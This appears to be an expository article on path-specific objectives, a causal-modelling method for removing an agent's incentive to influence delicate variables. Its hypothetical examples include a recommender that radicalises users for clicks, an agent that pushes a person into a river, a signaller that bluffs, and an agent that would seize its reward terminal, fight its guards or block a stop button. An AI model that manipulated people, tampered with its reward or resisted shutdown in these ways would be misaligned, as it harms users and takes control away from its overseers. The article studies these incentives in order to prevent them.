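# Removing Chosen Causal Pathways from an Agent's Optimisation Objective

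## How an objective comes to run through a variable

A path-specific objective is a goal for a decision-making system that counts only those effects of the system's actions that arrive by certain causal routes. The idea comes from work by statisticians and computer scientists on splitting the effect of one thing on another into the parts that travel along different routes. Researchers in AI safety took it up because an agent that maximises an objective will use anything that raises it, including things its designers would rather it left alone, such as a user's opinions, the process that computes its reward, or the button that shuts it down. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing from effects that pass through the chosen variable, but it may still influence that variable, and the outcome may still be unsafe.

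*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a running example of a content recommender that earns one point for every click. The designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The reward counts only clicks, but posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. A system that searches for the posts that get the most clicks will therefore favour posts that change the user's opinions in ways that increase clicks, if such posts exist.

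In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim for an agent with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences in any direction. Rewarding a recommender for users' good opinions and penalising it for bad ones would not achieve this. Somebody would have to write down which opinions are good, which they call an unenviable task, and even if that succeeded, the recommender would have a reason to push its users towards the approved opinions.

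### A causal model with two posts

The basic tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It consists of a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own random noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. The noise terms are the only source of randomness in the model, so their values determine the value of every variable.

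A small version of the recommender needs three variables. The post is calm or inflaming. The user's opinion is moderate or extreme; every user starts out moderate, and the opinion turns extreme after an inflaming post and only then. The click is 1 or 0, with a probability that depends on both the post and the opinion:

| Click rate | Moderate opinion | Extreme opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.5 | 0.3 |
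| Inflaming post | 0.4 | 0.9 |

To produce clicks at these rates, suppose the noise term is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the user clicks when it is at most ten times the rate. A moderate user who sees a calm post then clicks on a draw of 5 or less, and an extreme user who sees an inflaming post clicks on a draw of 9 or less.

The agent chooses only the post, so it can produce only two of the four cells. A calm post leaves the user moderate and gets 0.5 clicks on average. An inflaming post makes the user extreme and gets 0.9, so an agent that maximises clicks shows the inflaming post. But a user who stayed moderate would click less on the inflaming post (0.4) than on the calm one (0.5). The inflaming post gets more clicks only because it makes the user extreme, and extreme users click on it more than moderate users do.

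An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is different from observing that X = x. Suppose the recommender chooses its posts by tossing a fair coin. Every user with an extreme opinion has then seen the inflaming post, and 90% of these users click. Now suppose that something else, such as a scandal in the news, makes everyone's opinion extreme whichever post they saw. This is do(opinion = extreme). The half of users who saw the calm post click 30% of the time and the other half click 90% of the time, so the overall click rate is 60%. Carey gives the example of a lawn, where healthy grass is evidence that the sprinkler works, but laying healthy turf does not repair a sprinkler.

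Interventions alone cannot isolate the route through opinion, because do(post = calm) changes both the opinion and what the user has to click on. Isolating it requires a nested counterfactual, in which the opinion behaves as though the post had been calm while the post itself stays inflaming. Computing this takes two passes through the model with the same noise. The first pass sets the post to calm and records the resulting opinion, which is moderate. The second restores the inflaming post, holds the opinion at moderate, and computes the click. Let $D$ be the post, $O$ the opinion and $U$ the click. Then $O_d$ is the opinion under do(D = d), and $U_{O_d}$ is the click when the opinion takes that value and everything else runs as before. With the inflaming post on display and $d$ = calm, the average of $U_{O_d}$ is 0.4, which is the inflaming/moderate cell of the table, a combination that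 no choice of post can produce.

The same construction applies outside recommenders. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Doing so affects both attendance and test results. The nested counterfactual is the test result that would follow if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

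Counterfactuals of this kind require a more detailed model than interventions do. For example, a user whose draw is 7 clicks on the inflaming post. Had her opinion stayed moderate, she would not have clicked, because moderate users click on inflaming posts only when the draw is 1 to 4. If they clicked when the draw was 7 to 10 instead, every rate in the table would be the same, so no experiment could distinguish the two models, but she would have clicked even with a moderate opinion. Carey gives a pair of sprinkler models with the same property. The average of 0.4 is the same in both models here, because a calm post always leaves the user moderate. With more steps, two models that no experiment can distinguish can also give different averages.

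### Adding the agent

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and some are its utility. An arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the example, the post is the decision and the click is the utility. Arrows run from post to opinion, from opinion to click, and directly from post to click. An arrow into a decision would instead mean that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

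A decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

A graph specifies much less than a model. The graph has nodes and arrows, and the model adds the numbers, a distinction that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) maintain throughout *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. An arrow allows one variable to affect another but doesn't require it to. The real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out, since a missing arrow excludes a direct effect whatever the numbers are. Designers often know the arrows long before they know the numbers,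 because many arrows follow from how they built the system.

### The instrumental control incentive

The inflaming post pays because of what it does to opinion. Carey and colleagues turned this sort of observation into a definition of a "control incentive", and *Agent Incentives* (2021) gave it the name now in use, the instrumental control incentive. Call whatever the agent observes when it decides its context, $c$. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some context $c$ that can actually occur and some alternative decision $d$ such that

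$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid c] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid c].$$

The right side is the optimal agent's expected utility. The left side is what its expected utility would be if it acted the same way but $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$. If the two differ, some of the agent's utility depends on its influence over $X$.

In the two-post example, the agent observes nothing, so there is only one context, and the only optimal policy is to show the inflaming post. The right-hand side is 0.9. On the left-hand side, with $d$ = calm, the post stays inflaming but the opinion reverts to moderate, so the expected click rate is 0.4. The two sides differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With $d$ = inflaming, both sides would be 0.9, which is why the 2020 definition states explicitly that some suitable $d$ must exist. Later statements of the definition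 leave this implicit.

The formula uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so the concept is a little wider than its name suggests. If the inflaming/moderate rate rises from 0.4 to 1, the agent still shows the inflaming post, because 0.9 is still greater than 0.5, but the left-hand side is now 1. The shift in opinion now reduces the agent's clicks by 0.1 on average, yet it still counts as an incentive under the definition. In the original example the influence increases clicks, which is the case that worries designers.

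An older concept, which Everitt and colleagues called an intervention incentive, covered every variable that the agent would benefit from being able to set. This proved too broad. As Carey and colleagues observe, a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, so it has an intervention incentive on the resignation even when none of its moves could cause it. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the instrumental version as a refinement to variables that the agent is both able and willing to control. A recommender might do better if its users had extreme opinions, but if those opinions were fixed, it could not influence them and the refined concept would not apply. *Agent Incentives* also defines a response incentive, which covers variables that an optimal decision must respond to.

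### Reading the incentive off the graph

Designers seldom have the numbers needed to check the definition, but they can use a test that requires only the graph. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. In the example, post → opinion → click is such a path.

Half of the claim is that there can be no incentive without a path. If the decision has no directed path to $X$, then changing the decision does not change $X$, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ has no effect. If instead $X$ has no directed path to the utility, the replacement may change $X$ but does not affect the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every value of the noise, so their averages are also equal, whatever functions one attaches to the graph.

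For the converse, suppose there is a path. The proof builds a model on that graph in which the incentive appears. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now give $X$ the value it would have had under decision 0, which is 0. The rest of the path copies that value, so the utility falls from 1 to 0, and there is therefore an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

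If the graph has no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive. Saying that a graph with a path "admits" the incentive means only that *some* model with that graph has it, and that model may be a contrived one full of copying. Two changes to the click rates show how much this leaves open.

If the inflaming/extreme rate is lowered from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent shows the calm post and earns 0.5 clicks. The agent still has an incentive to influence opinion, because a calm post would earn only 0.3 from an extreme user, but the incentive is now to keep users moderate, which few people would object to. If the calm/extreme rate is also raised from 0.3 to 0.5, opinion still affects clicks on inflaming posts (0.4 against 0.2), so the arrow from opinion to click remains and all three sets of numbers share one graph. But the agent shows the calm post and earns 0.5 whatever the user thinks, so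 it no longer has an incentive to influence opinion.

So a path is a reason to look closer, but how much to worry depends on information the graph does not contain. Carey notes that the criterion does not show how strong an incentive is, and that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence, that it may be present in almost all models, but this has not been proved.

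For design, the graph is useful for showing which control incentives an agent cannot have. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses it this way to analyse a training method in which the agent optimises one step at a time. In the graph, when such an agent picks an action, it can have control incentives on the state and rewards of that step, but not on any later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its total reward over many steps, so its graph has paths through every later state and reward.

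Both the definition and the test concern a single decision, but real recommenders make many, and an incentive at one decision can depend on how the agent handles the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9, 9. An agent that has entered the first 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that began with an 8 has none, since nothing it does next will open the lock. Incentives across such a sequence can be defined in several ways, depending on whether one considers all policies or only optimal ones. The part of the test that rules out an incentive holds under all these definitions. If every decision but one is treated as a chance event, and the graph then has no path from the remaining decision through $X$ to utility, there is no incentive on $X$ at that decision.

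### Delicate variables

The test identifies the click as well as the opinion, because a path in the graph leads from the post to the click. This is acceptable, since the recommender is meant to influence clicks. Designers therefore have to judge which incentives to remove, as the graph alone does not determine this. To guide that judgement, Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate when it is both "subtle", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

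They give five reasons why a suitable reward may be unavailable. First, there may be no ethical ranking of the variable's values, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine; political views are the standard example. Second, a ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. Third, the reward may be clear but impossible to enforce. If the variable is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that has altered the device may no longer receive the penalty for altering it. Fourth, the law may forbid the agent from deliberately influencing the variable. The price of an asset is easy to measure and reward, but an agent that deliberately moves it may be committing market manipulation. Fifth, designers may leave a variable out because of its role in a larger arrangement. For example, one agent's performance score may be another agent's input. Similarly, a judge may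 have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

These five reasons differ more than the single word "subtle" suggests. Much work on reward design has gone into better methods for learning what people value. Such methods would help with the second reason and perhaps the first, but not with the other three, where the designers may already know what they want. Leaving the variable out of the reward doesn't solve any of the five. The click reward doesn't include opinion, but it still gives the agent a reason to change opinion, because opinion interacts with something the reward does include.

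"Deliberate" also needs a definition that applies to software. Farquhar and colleagues, following an account of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, say that an agent influences a variable intentionally when it influences the variable and has an incentive to do so. This definition doesn't require inspecting the agent's inner workings. It also links the informal worry to the formal definition by implying that an instrumental control incentive on a manipulable variable is dangerous. They treat harm from influence that the agent has no incentive to exert separately, as a problem of stability.

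Most of what a recommender affects is not delicate. Its designers may know exactly how to price the bandwidth its videos use, and they may be glad for it to win users' loyalty with a good service, but still want users' preferences to be off limits. An objective that ignored all of the agent's effects on users would remove the incentive to earn loyalty along with the incentive to manipulate. The designers need to remove only the contribution of the path post → opinion → click, and keep that of the direct path from post to click.

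## Cutting the path: the path-specific objective

The designers of the two-post recommender edit the model the agent uses to compare its options so that it keeps the direct path from post to click but drops the path through opinion. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw the graph of post, opinion and click.
2. Choose the arrows to cut. Here there is only one, from post to opinion.
3. Pick a baseline, a default action to compare the others with. Take the calm post.
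4. Work out which opinion would follow from the baseline (moderate), and give the opinion that value whichever post the agent is considering.
5. Score each post in the edited model.
6. Show the post with the higher score to a real user, whose opinion responds to it as it always did.

The calm post still scores 0.5. The inflaming post now scores 0.4, the rate at which moderate users click on it, so the agent shows the calm post. Relative to the baseline, the inflaming post's total effect on clicks was 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, but its effect along the direct path alone is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

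The edit changes only how the agent scores its options. A real user who saw the inflaming post would still turn extreme and click 90% of the time, but those extra clicks no longer count in the agent's choice. The baseline matters as much as the cut. If the designers had picked the inflaming post as the baseline, the opinion in the edited model would be extreme, the scores would be 0.3 and 0.9, and the agent would keep inflaming people.

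### Pearl's definition

The figure of −0.1 is a path-specific effect, a quantity that Pearl defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Until then, researchers usually measured a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable constant and varying the cause. They had no equivalent method for indirect effects, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold constant. Pearl solved this by letting the intermediate variable take the value it would have had under a different action.

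Write $d$ for the inflaming post and $\bar d$ for the calm baseline. What Pearl calls the natural direct effect changes the post and leaves the opinion as it would have been under the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar d}] = 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1.$$

The natural indirect effect keeps the calm post and changes the opinion to what the inflaming post would have produced:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\bar d,\,O_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar d}] = 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2.$$

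Both parts are negative, yet the total effect is +0.4, because the extra clicks come from combining an inflaming post with an extreme opinion, and neither part includes that combination. In a linear model the two parts would add up to the total. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, going back from inflaming to calm through opinion alone lowers the click rate from 0.9 to 0.4, an effect of −0.5, so the total is −0.1 − (−0.5) = +0.4. This drop of 0.5 is also the gap that revealed the agent's instrumental control incentive on opinion, and *Agent Incentives* notes that such an incentive always corresponds to a natural indirect effect.

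A designer therefore has to compute the score from the edited model, rather than by subtracting opinion's own contribution from the total effect. That subtraction would give the inflaming post a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = +0.6, which is higher than its total effect of +0.4.

Pearl's general definition covers any set of paths. Let $g$ be the part of the graph that contains the permitted arrows, and let $X$ change from a reference value $x^*$ to $x$. For each variable $V_i$, divide its direct causes into those whose arrow to $V_i$ lies in $g$ and those whose arrow does not. Then replace the function $f_i$ that computes $V_i$ with

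$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big).$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ are the causes with a permitted arrow, which keep their current values. The remaining causes, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$, take the values they would have had under do(X = x*) with the same noise $u$. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$ in this rewritten model.

Pearl illustrates the definition with a graph in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. Suppose only the path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ should count. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would block that path. The definition instead uses the new value of $Z$ and the old value of $X$ to compute $W$, and the new value of $W$ and the old value of $Z$ to compute $Y$, so $Z$ has two values at once.

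### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues had an agent maximise the kind of effect that Pearl wanted to measure. Let $a$ be a candidate action, $\bar a$ the baseline action, $Z$ the delicate variable, $\mathcal U$ the total utility and $G'$ the graph that remains after the cut. For a single decision, the path-specific objective for $a$ is the effect on $\mathcal U$ of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$, transmitted only along the paths in $G'$.

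Their main result puts this in a simpler form. With every path from the action to $Z$ cut, each function that takes $Z$ as an input receives $Z_{\bar a}$, the value $Z$ would have had under the baseline. The effect is therefore the difference between two utilities in the edited model, one under $a$ and one under $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal U_{\bar a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal U_{\bar a}(\varepsilon),$$

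where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The equality holds because $Z$ already equals $Z_{\bar a}$ when the agent takes $\bar a$, so holding it there changes nothing. The last term does not contain $a$. It is the same for all candidate actions and cannot affect which of them comes out best, so the agent can drop it and maximise the average of $\mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$. In words, the objective is ordinary utility with the delicate variable held at its baseline response. For the two posts, it makes no difference whether the agent compares −0.1 with 0 or 0.4 with 0.5.

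An agent that maximises this objective is an ordinary utility maximiser in the edited model, so we can use the edited graph to determine its incentives. That graph has no directed path from the action to $Z$, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$, whatever the model's numerical values. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent may still affect $Z$ systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

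### Arrows, variables and rewards

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, compare an arrow in a causal graph to a wire between two devices. If the wire is cut, the receiving device still needs an input, so the result is undefined until someone chooses what to feed into the open end. To measure the strength of an arrow, they fed in random values drawn from the distribution of the variable at the sending end. A path-specific objective uses the baseline action as the input instead.

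Intervening on a variable changes its value for everything downstream, whereas intervening on an arrow changes it only for the variable the arrow points to. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives the example of nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking harmed the heart only through nicotine, a person who switched to them would count as a non-smoker for smoking's effect on the heart and as a smoker for all its other effects. Likewise, in the edited recommender, the post counts as calm for its effect on the opinion and as inflaming for its effect on the click.

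Fixing the opinion at moderate would have given the same two scores, but only because every user in the example is moderate under the baseline. Pearl, who describes his approach as "path switching, instead of variable fixing", gives an example where fixing a variable gives a different result from leaving it at its baseline value. A patient takes aspirin if and only if she receives a certain drug, because the drug gives her headaches, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has an effect if her aspirin intake is fixed at some positive dose, but none if her intake stays at zero, as it would be without the drug. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without the headaches needs the second comparison, with each patient at her own usual intake. Setting "headache" to zero for everyone would not work either, since people also get headaches for other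 reasons.

The same difference appears in the recommender once users vary. Suppose one user in ten is already extreme and stays extreme whatever she sees, and the agent can observe this. With the arrow cut, her opinion in the edited model is still extreme, because the post did not cause it. The agent scores the calm post 0.3 and the inflaming one 0.9 for her, so it shows her the inflaming post. If the designers had instead fixed everyone's opinion at moderate, the agent would score the calm post 0.5 and the inflaming one 0.4, show her the calm post, and get a click 30% of the time. Some designers might prefer that result, but fixing her opinion does more than remove an incentive to change it, since the agent also ignores the opinion she has.

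Deleting the opinion variable achieves less than either operation. The click reward already omits opinion. Engineers might also omit it from the model and fit a predictor of clicks to past data, with the post as its only input. The predictor would learn click rates of 0.5 and 0.9, because everyone in the data who saw the inflaming post had turned extreme before clicking. Janzing and colleagues call this ignoring an arrow, as opposed to cutting it.

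The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* has to avoid this mistake. Its reward comes from the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences instead of from real clicks. The model must base its predictions on the user's opinions as they were before earlier posts changed them, and the paper suggests training it to predict how each post would do if the user saw it on its own. This is a reasonable remedy where opinions shift over a series of posts. In the two-post example, however, a single post changes the user's opinion before she clicks, so even that model would learn 0.9.

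### Many steps

Real recommenders act repeatedly, which gives the agent more routes to the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment's state at each step $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and an ordinary part $S_t$, which they call robust. Each part, like the action $A_t$, can affect both parts at the next step.

For the action at step $t$, the designers have to cut the arrows from the action to the next delicate state, $A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$, and from the ordinary state to the next delicate state, $S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$, at every step $t' \geq t$. Without the second cut, the agent could still rely on affecting the delicate state through the ordinary state. Suppose a gripping post makes a user stay longer, time on the site is part of the ordinary state, and long sessions shift opinions. An agent that could not rely on its posts to change opinions directly could still rely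 on the long sessions to do so.

The other arrows stay, so opinions still carry over from one step to the next and affect clicks and the ordinary state. When planning, the agent therefore takes into account the opinions it expects users to have.

When the agent makes more than one decision, how good a post is depends on what the agent will show next, so the counterfactual is undefined until the later decisions also have a policy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assign all later steps the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. This turns later actions into ordinary variables and leaves only one decision, the case the graphical test covers.

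The designers also need a value for the delicate variable at each later step. They may take it from a default policy, a rule about how the variable usually develops, or the variable's present state. The value must not depend on anything downstream of the current action, because the agent could then influence it and reopen the path. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot reveal the resulting scores, so Farquhar and colleagues compute them in simulation.

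### The barging test

In a small test of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate variable.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
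| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent chooses the actions with the highest total reward. Barging and then taking the short way earns 0 + 10 = 10, while the long way earns 1, so the agent barges and the person ends up in the river.

The path-specific agent uses the person's current position as its replacement value. While the person is on the path, the edited model keeps them there whatever the agent does. Barging earns nothing and doesn't clear the path, and the short way also earns nothing. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

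Now suppose the person has fallen into the river for some other reason. The current position is "river" and the edited model keeps it there, so the short way scores 10 and the long way scores 1. The agent takes the short way. It reacts to a change in the delicate variable, though it would not have tried to cause that change.

To show both halves of this behaviour in one run, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It usually takes the long way and earns 1. Occasionally it barges into the person by accident, then deliberately takes the short way on its next move and earns 10. They report an average return of 1.43.

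They also compute a second score, which subtracts 11 points for barging. The standard agent gets −1 on this score, the path-specific agent without random actions gets 1, and the fallible one gets 0.9. The difference between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the fallible agent shoves somebody in about one episode in twenty. An agent that kept to the long way even after an accidental shove would incur the same penalty without collecting the 10, and so do worse. In a problem this small, the designers could have put the penalty into the reward. The method is for variables where nobody can write down such a penalty. There, the designers would see only the ordinary return, on which the well-behaved agent looks worse than the standard one (1 against 10).

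The example also shows that the cut does little to restrain the agent. The agent leaves the person alone only because barging wastes a move in the edited model. If delay carried no penalty, barging first and then taking the long way would earn 0 + 1 = 1, the same as setting off at once, and the objective would give no reason to prefer either. Once the person is in the water, the objective gives the agent no reason to help them out.

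### When influence is the only way to succeed

The cut removes wanted influence along with unwanted influence, as two small games show. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use the path-specific objective to stop one player from deceiving another. They turn the procedure into a training method that removes the chosen arrows, gives each variable that has lost an input a natural distribution (or a fixed policy, if the variable is another player's decision), and trains the agent in the reduced game.

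In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent's policy is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, so it bluffs by defending and the opponent wrongly takes it for strong.

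Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision. In the reduced game, the signaller's action doesn't affect whether the opponent attacks. The signaller can affect only the payoff of 1 for choosing the suitable action, so the weak signaller learns to retreat. Honesty lowers the signaller's average payoff in the real game only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, one player sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report, and the other player guesses the number. The sender gains when the guess is right, except that one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong guess. The sender can gain only by influencing the guess, so cutting the arrow from its report to the guess makes all reports score the same, and the sender learns neither honest nor dishonest reporting.

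Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, in which a monitor checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and a definition of deception precise enough to check in every situation. Checking every situation is feasible in games of this size but may not be in larger ones. The cut needs no definition of deception, but without one it cannot distinguish deceiving people from teaching them.

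### Planning in a deliberately false model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a similar design for hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. He describes each agent with two diagrams, one of the "learning world", where the agent acts and collects observations, and one of the "planning world", the model in which it searches for the best action. An ordinary agent's planning world projects the learning world as accurately as its data allow, whereas the designers of a counterfactual planner deliberately make its planning world inaccurate in a specific way. The planner finds the best action in this inaccurate model and then takes it in the real world.

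More data will not correct the error. The agent learns its predictions from real observations, but at every step it applies the designers' edit when it builds a new planning world.

Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. At first the function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its actuators to enter a new function that gives 10^10000 points whatever happens. In an accurate planning world, an agent that enters the new function gets a reward of 0 now and 10^10000 at the next step, so it enters the function. It would fight the people who guard the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

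To remove this incentive, Holtman reroutes arrows in the false planning world so that every future reward depends on the function that is in the terminal now. Entering the huge function then earns 0 immediately and brings no advantage later, whereas making paperclips earns 10 immediately, so the agent makes paperclips. When people change the function, the agent plans with the new one from the next step on, much as the agent by the river takes the short way once it is clear.

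Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows that lead into the delicate variable, so the agent cannot influence it in the edited model. Holtman instead reroutes the arrows that lead out of it, so the terminal's signal still changes in the planning world but no longer affects any reward. He calls an agent indifferent to a variable if its expected utility would be the same no matter what determined that variable. The path-specific recommender is not indifferent to opinion in this sense. Its expected clicks would change if something else made users extreme, but in the edited model it cannot make them extreme itself.

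Holtman generalises the example into a method. The designer draws the planning world, finds every path from a decision through the chosen variable to a reward, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. Deleting all the rewards would also achieve this but make the agent useless, so the designer has to find an edit that still leads to useful behaviour in the real world.

He treats a stop button in much the same way. The real button works, but in the planning world the agent carries on after somebody presses it, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing the press. However, such an agent also has no reason to prepare for being stopped. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, addresses this by having the agent plan for a mixture of worlds, some with a shutdown instruction and some without, in proportions it assumes it cannot influence. *Human Control*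 (2023) classes this as a special case of a path-specific objective, in which the path from the agent's first action to the instruction is cut.

Removing the direct incentive still leaves indirect ones, and Holtman gives two examples. In the first, an agent that maximises paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and its model of those people may predict that threats work better once it has blocked their way to the stop button. In the second, the agent might dismantle the input terminal for spare parts or scrap metal, because the edit covers the terminal's signal but the physical terminal is still part of the ordinary state. Holtman addresses this second incentive with ordinary engineering, by putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping the factory supplied with cheaper metal.

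## Taking the replacement distribution from the agent's own policy

How well a path-specific objective works depends on the baseline its designers choose. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a rule that removes this choice by taking the replacement values from the agent's own behaviour. Olah had the idea, and Taylor helped to formalise it. Their first example is an agent that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the source code of the program that computes the signal, so it gains nothing by rewriting the code.

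### A best reply to itself

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel it should ignore, $C$ the outcome and $U(C)$ the utility. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two probability distributions over actions. The rule scores $d'$ against $d$ as follows:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad\text{where } A \sim d,\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

To score $d'$ against $d$, we draw an action from $d$, let it take effect, and record only the resulting value of $B$. We then draw a separate action from $d'$, hold $B$ at the recorded value, and see what outcome follows. Changing $d'$ cannot affect $B$, because the draw from $d$ has already fixed it. A distribution $d$ is optimal if setting $d' = d$ maximises $v_d(d')$.

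For any one $d$, maximising $v_d$ amounts to cutting the path through $B$ and using $d$ as the baseline. Taylor and Olah add that the agent must then behave according to $d$. This keeps its expectations about $B$ realistic, which a distribution fixed in advance may not do. A comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* gives the example of a baseline of random actions, under which nobody would press the shutdown button. An agent with that baseline would be sure that nobody would press the button, and would not check.

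However, the rule does not reliably stop the two-post recommender from inflaming people. Suppose the recommender shows the inflaming post with probability $p$, so that a fraction $p$ of users turn extreme. With opinions held at those proportions, a calm post scores $0.5 - 0.2p$ and an inflaming post scores $0.4 + 0.5p$. If $p$ is 0, the calm post scores higher, so never inflaming anyone is a best reply to itself. If $p$ is 1, the inflaming post scores 0.9 against 0.3, so always inflaming people is also a best reply to itself. The third solution is a mixture with $p = 1/7$, where the two posts tie. The rule does not favour the calm solution over the one that always inflames. In the latter, the recommender takes its users' extreme opinions as given and shows them the posts they click on, even though it made them extreme.

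### Why a solution exists, and why it may be random

Other problems have no solution unless the agent randomises. A commenter on the post suggested a very small example. The agent outputs $A$, which is 0 or 1, and an antagonist copies it to $B$. The utility is $A$ XOR $B$, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. They always match, so in reality every policy earns 0.

Under the rule, an agent that always outputs 0 faces $B = 0$ and would score higher by outputting 1. The reverse holds for an agent that always outputs 1. If the agent outputs 1 with probability $p$, then outputting 1 scores $1 - p$ and outputting 0 scores $p$, so a 50–50 policy is the only one the agent cannot improve on. That policy scores 0.5, which is higher than its true utility because the rule combines the $B$ from one coin toss with the output from another, and two tosses differ half the time.

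With finitely many actions there is always a solution of this kind, as Taylor and Olah show with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the result that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. For each $d$, collect all its best replies. The theorem guarantees that some $d$ belongs to its own collection, provided that four conditions hold:

- The distributions form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.
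- Every $d$ has at least one best reply. It does, since some action must score highest.
- The best replies to $d$ form a convex set. They do, since a mixture of two equally good replies is just as good.
- The collection has a "closed graph": if a sequence of distributions approaches $d$, and best replies to them approach $d'$, then $d'$ is a best reply to $d$. This follows because $v_d(d')$ varies continuously with both distributions.

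Without randomisation the first condition fails, as there is nothing between the single actions 0 and 1.

The restriction to finitely many actions also matters, as an example from machine learning shows. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later meet. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. For a single model, this is the same best-reply condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recounts a case in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

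Randomising would not help Taylor and Olah's rule here. If the outcome is 1 with probability $q$, the only best prediction is $q$, so a mixture of different predictions is never a best reply, and no single prediction is stable either. The jump at one half breaks the closed-graph condition. Farina and Perdomo do obtain approximately stable mixtures in such cases, but they compare the models' average loss, each on the data it produced, with the loss any single model would have on all the data pooled. Taylor and Olah's rule instead pairs each action with a $B$ from an independent draw.

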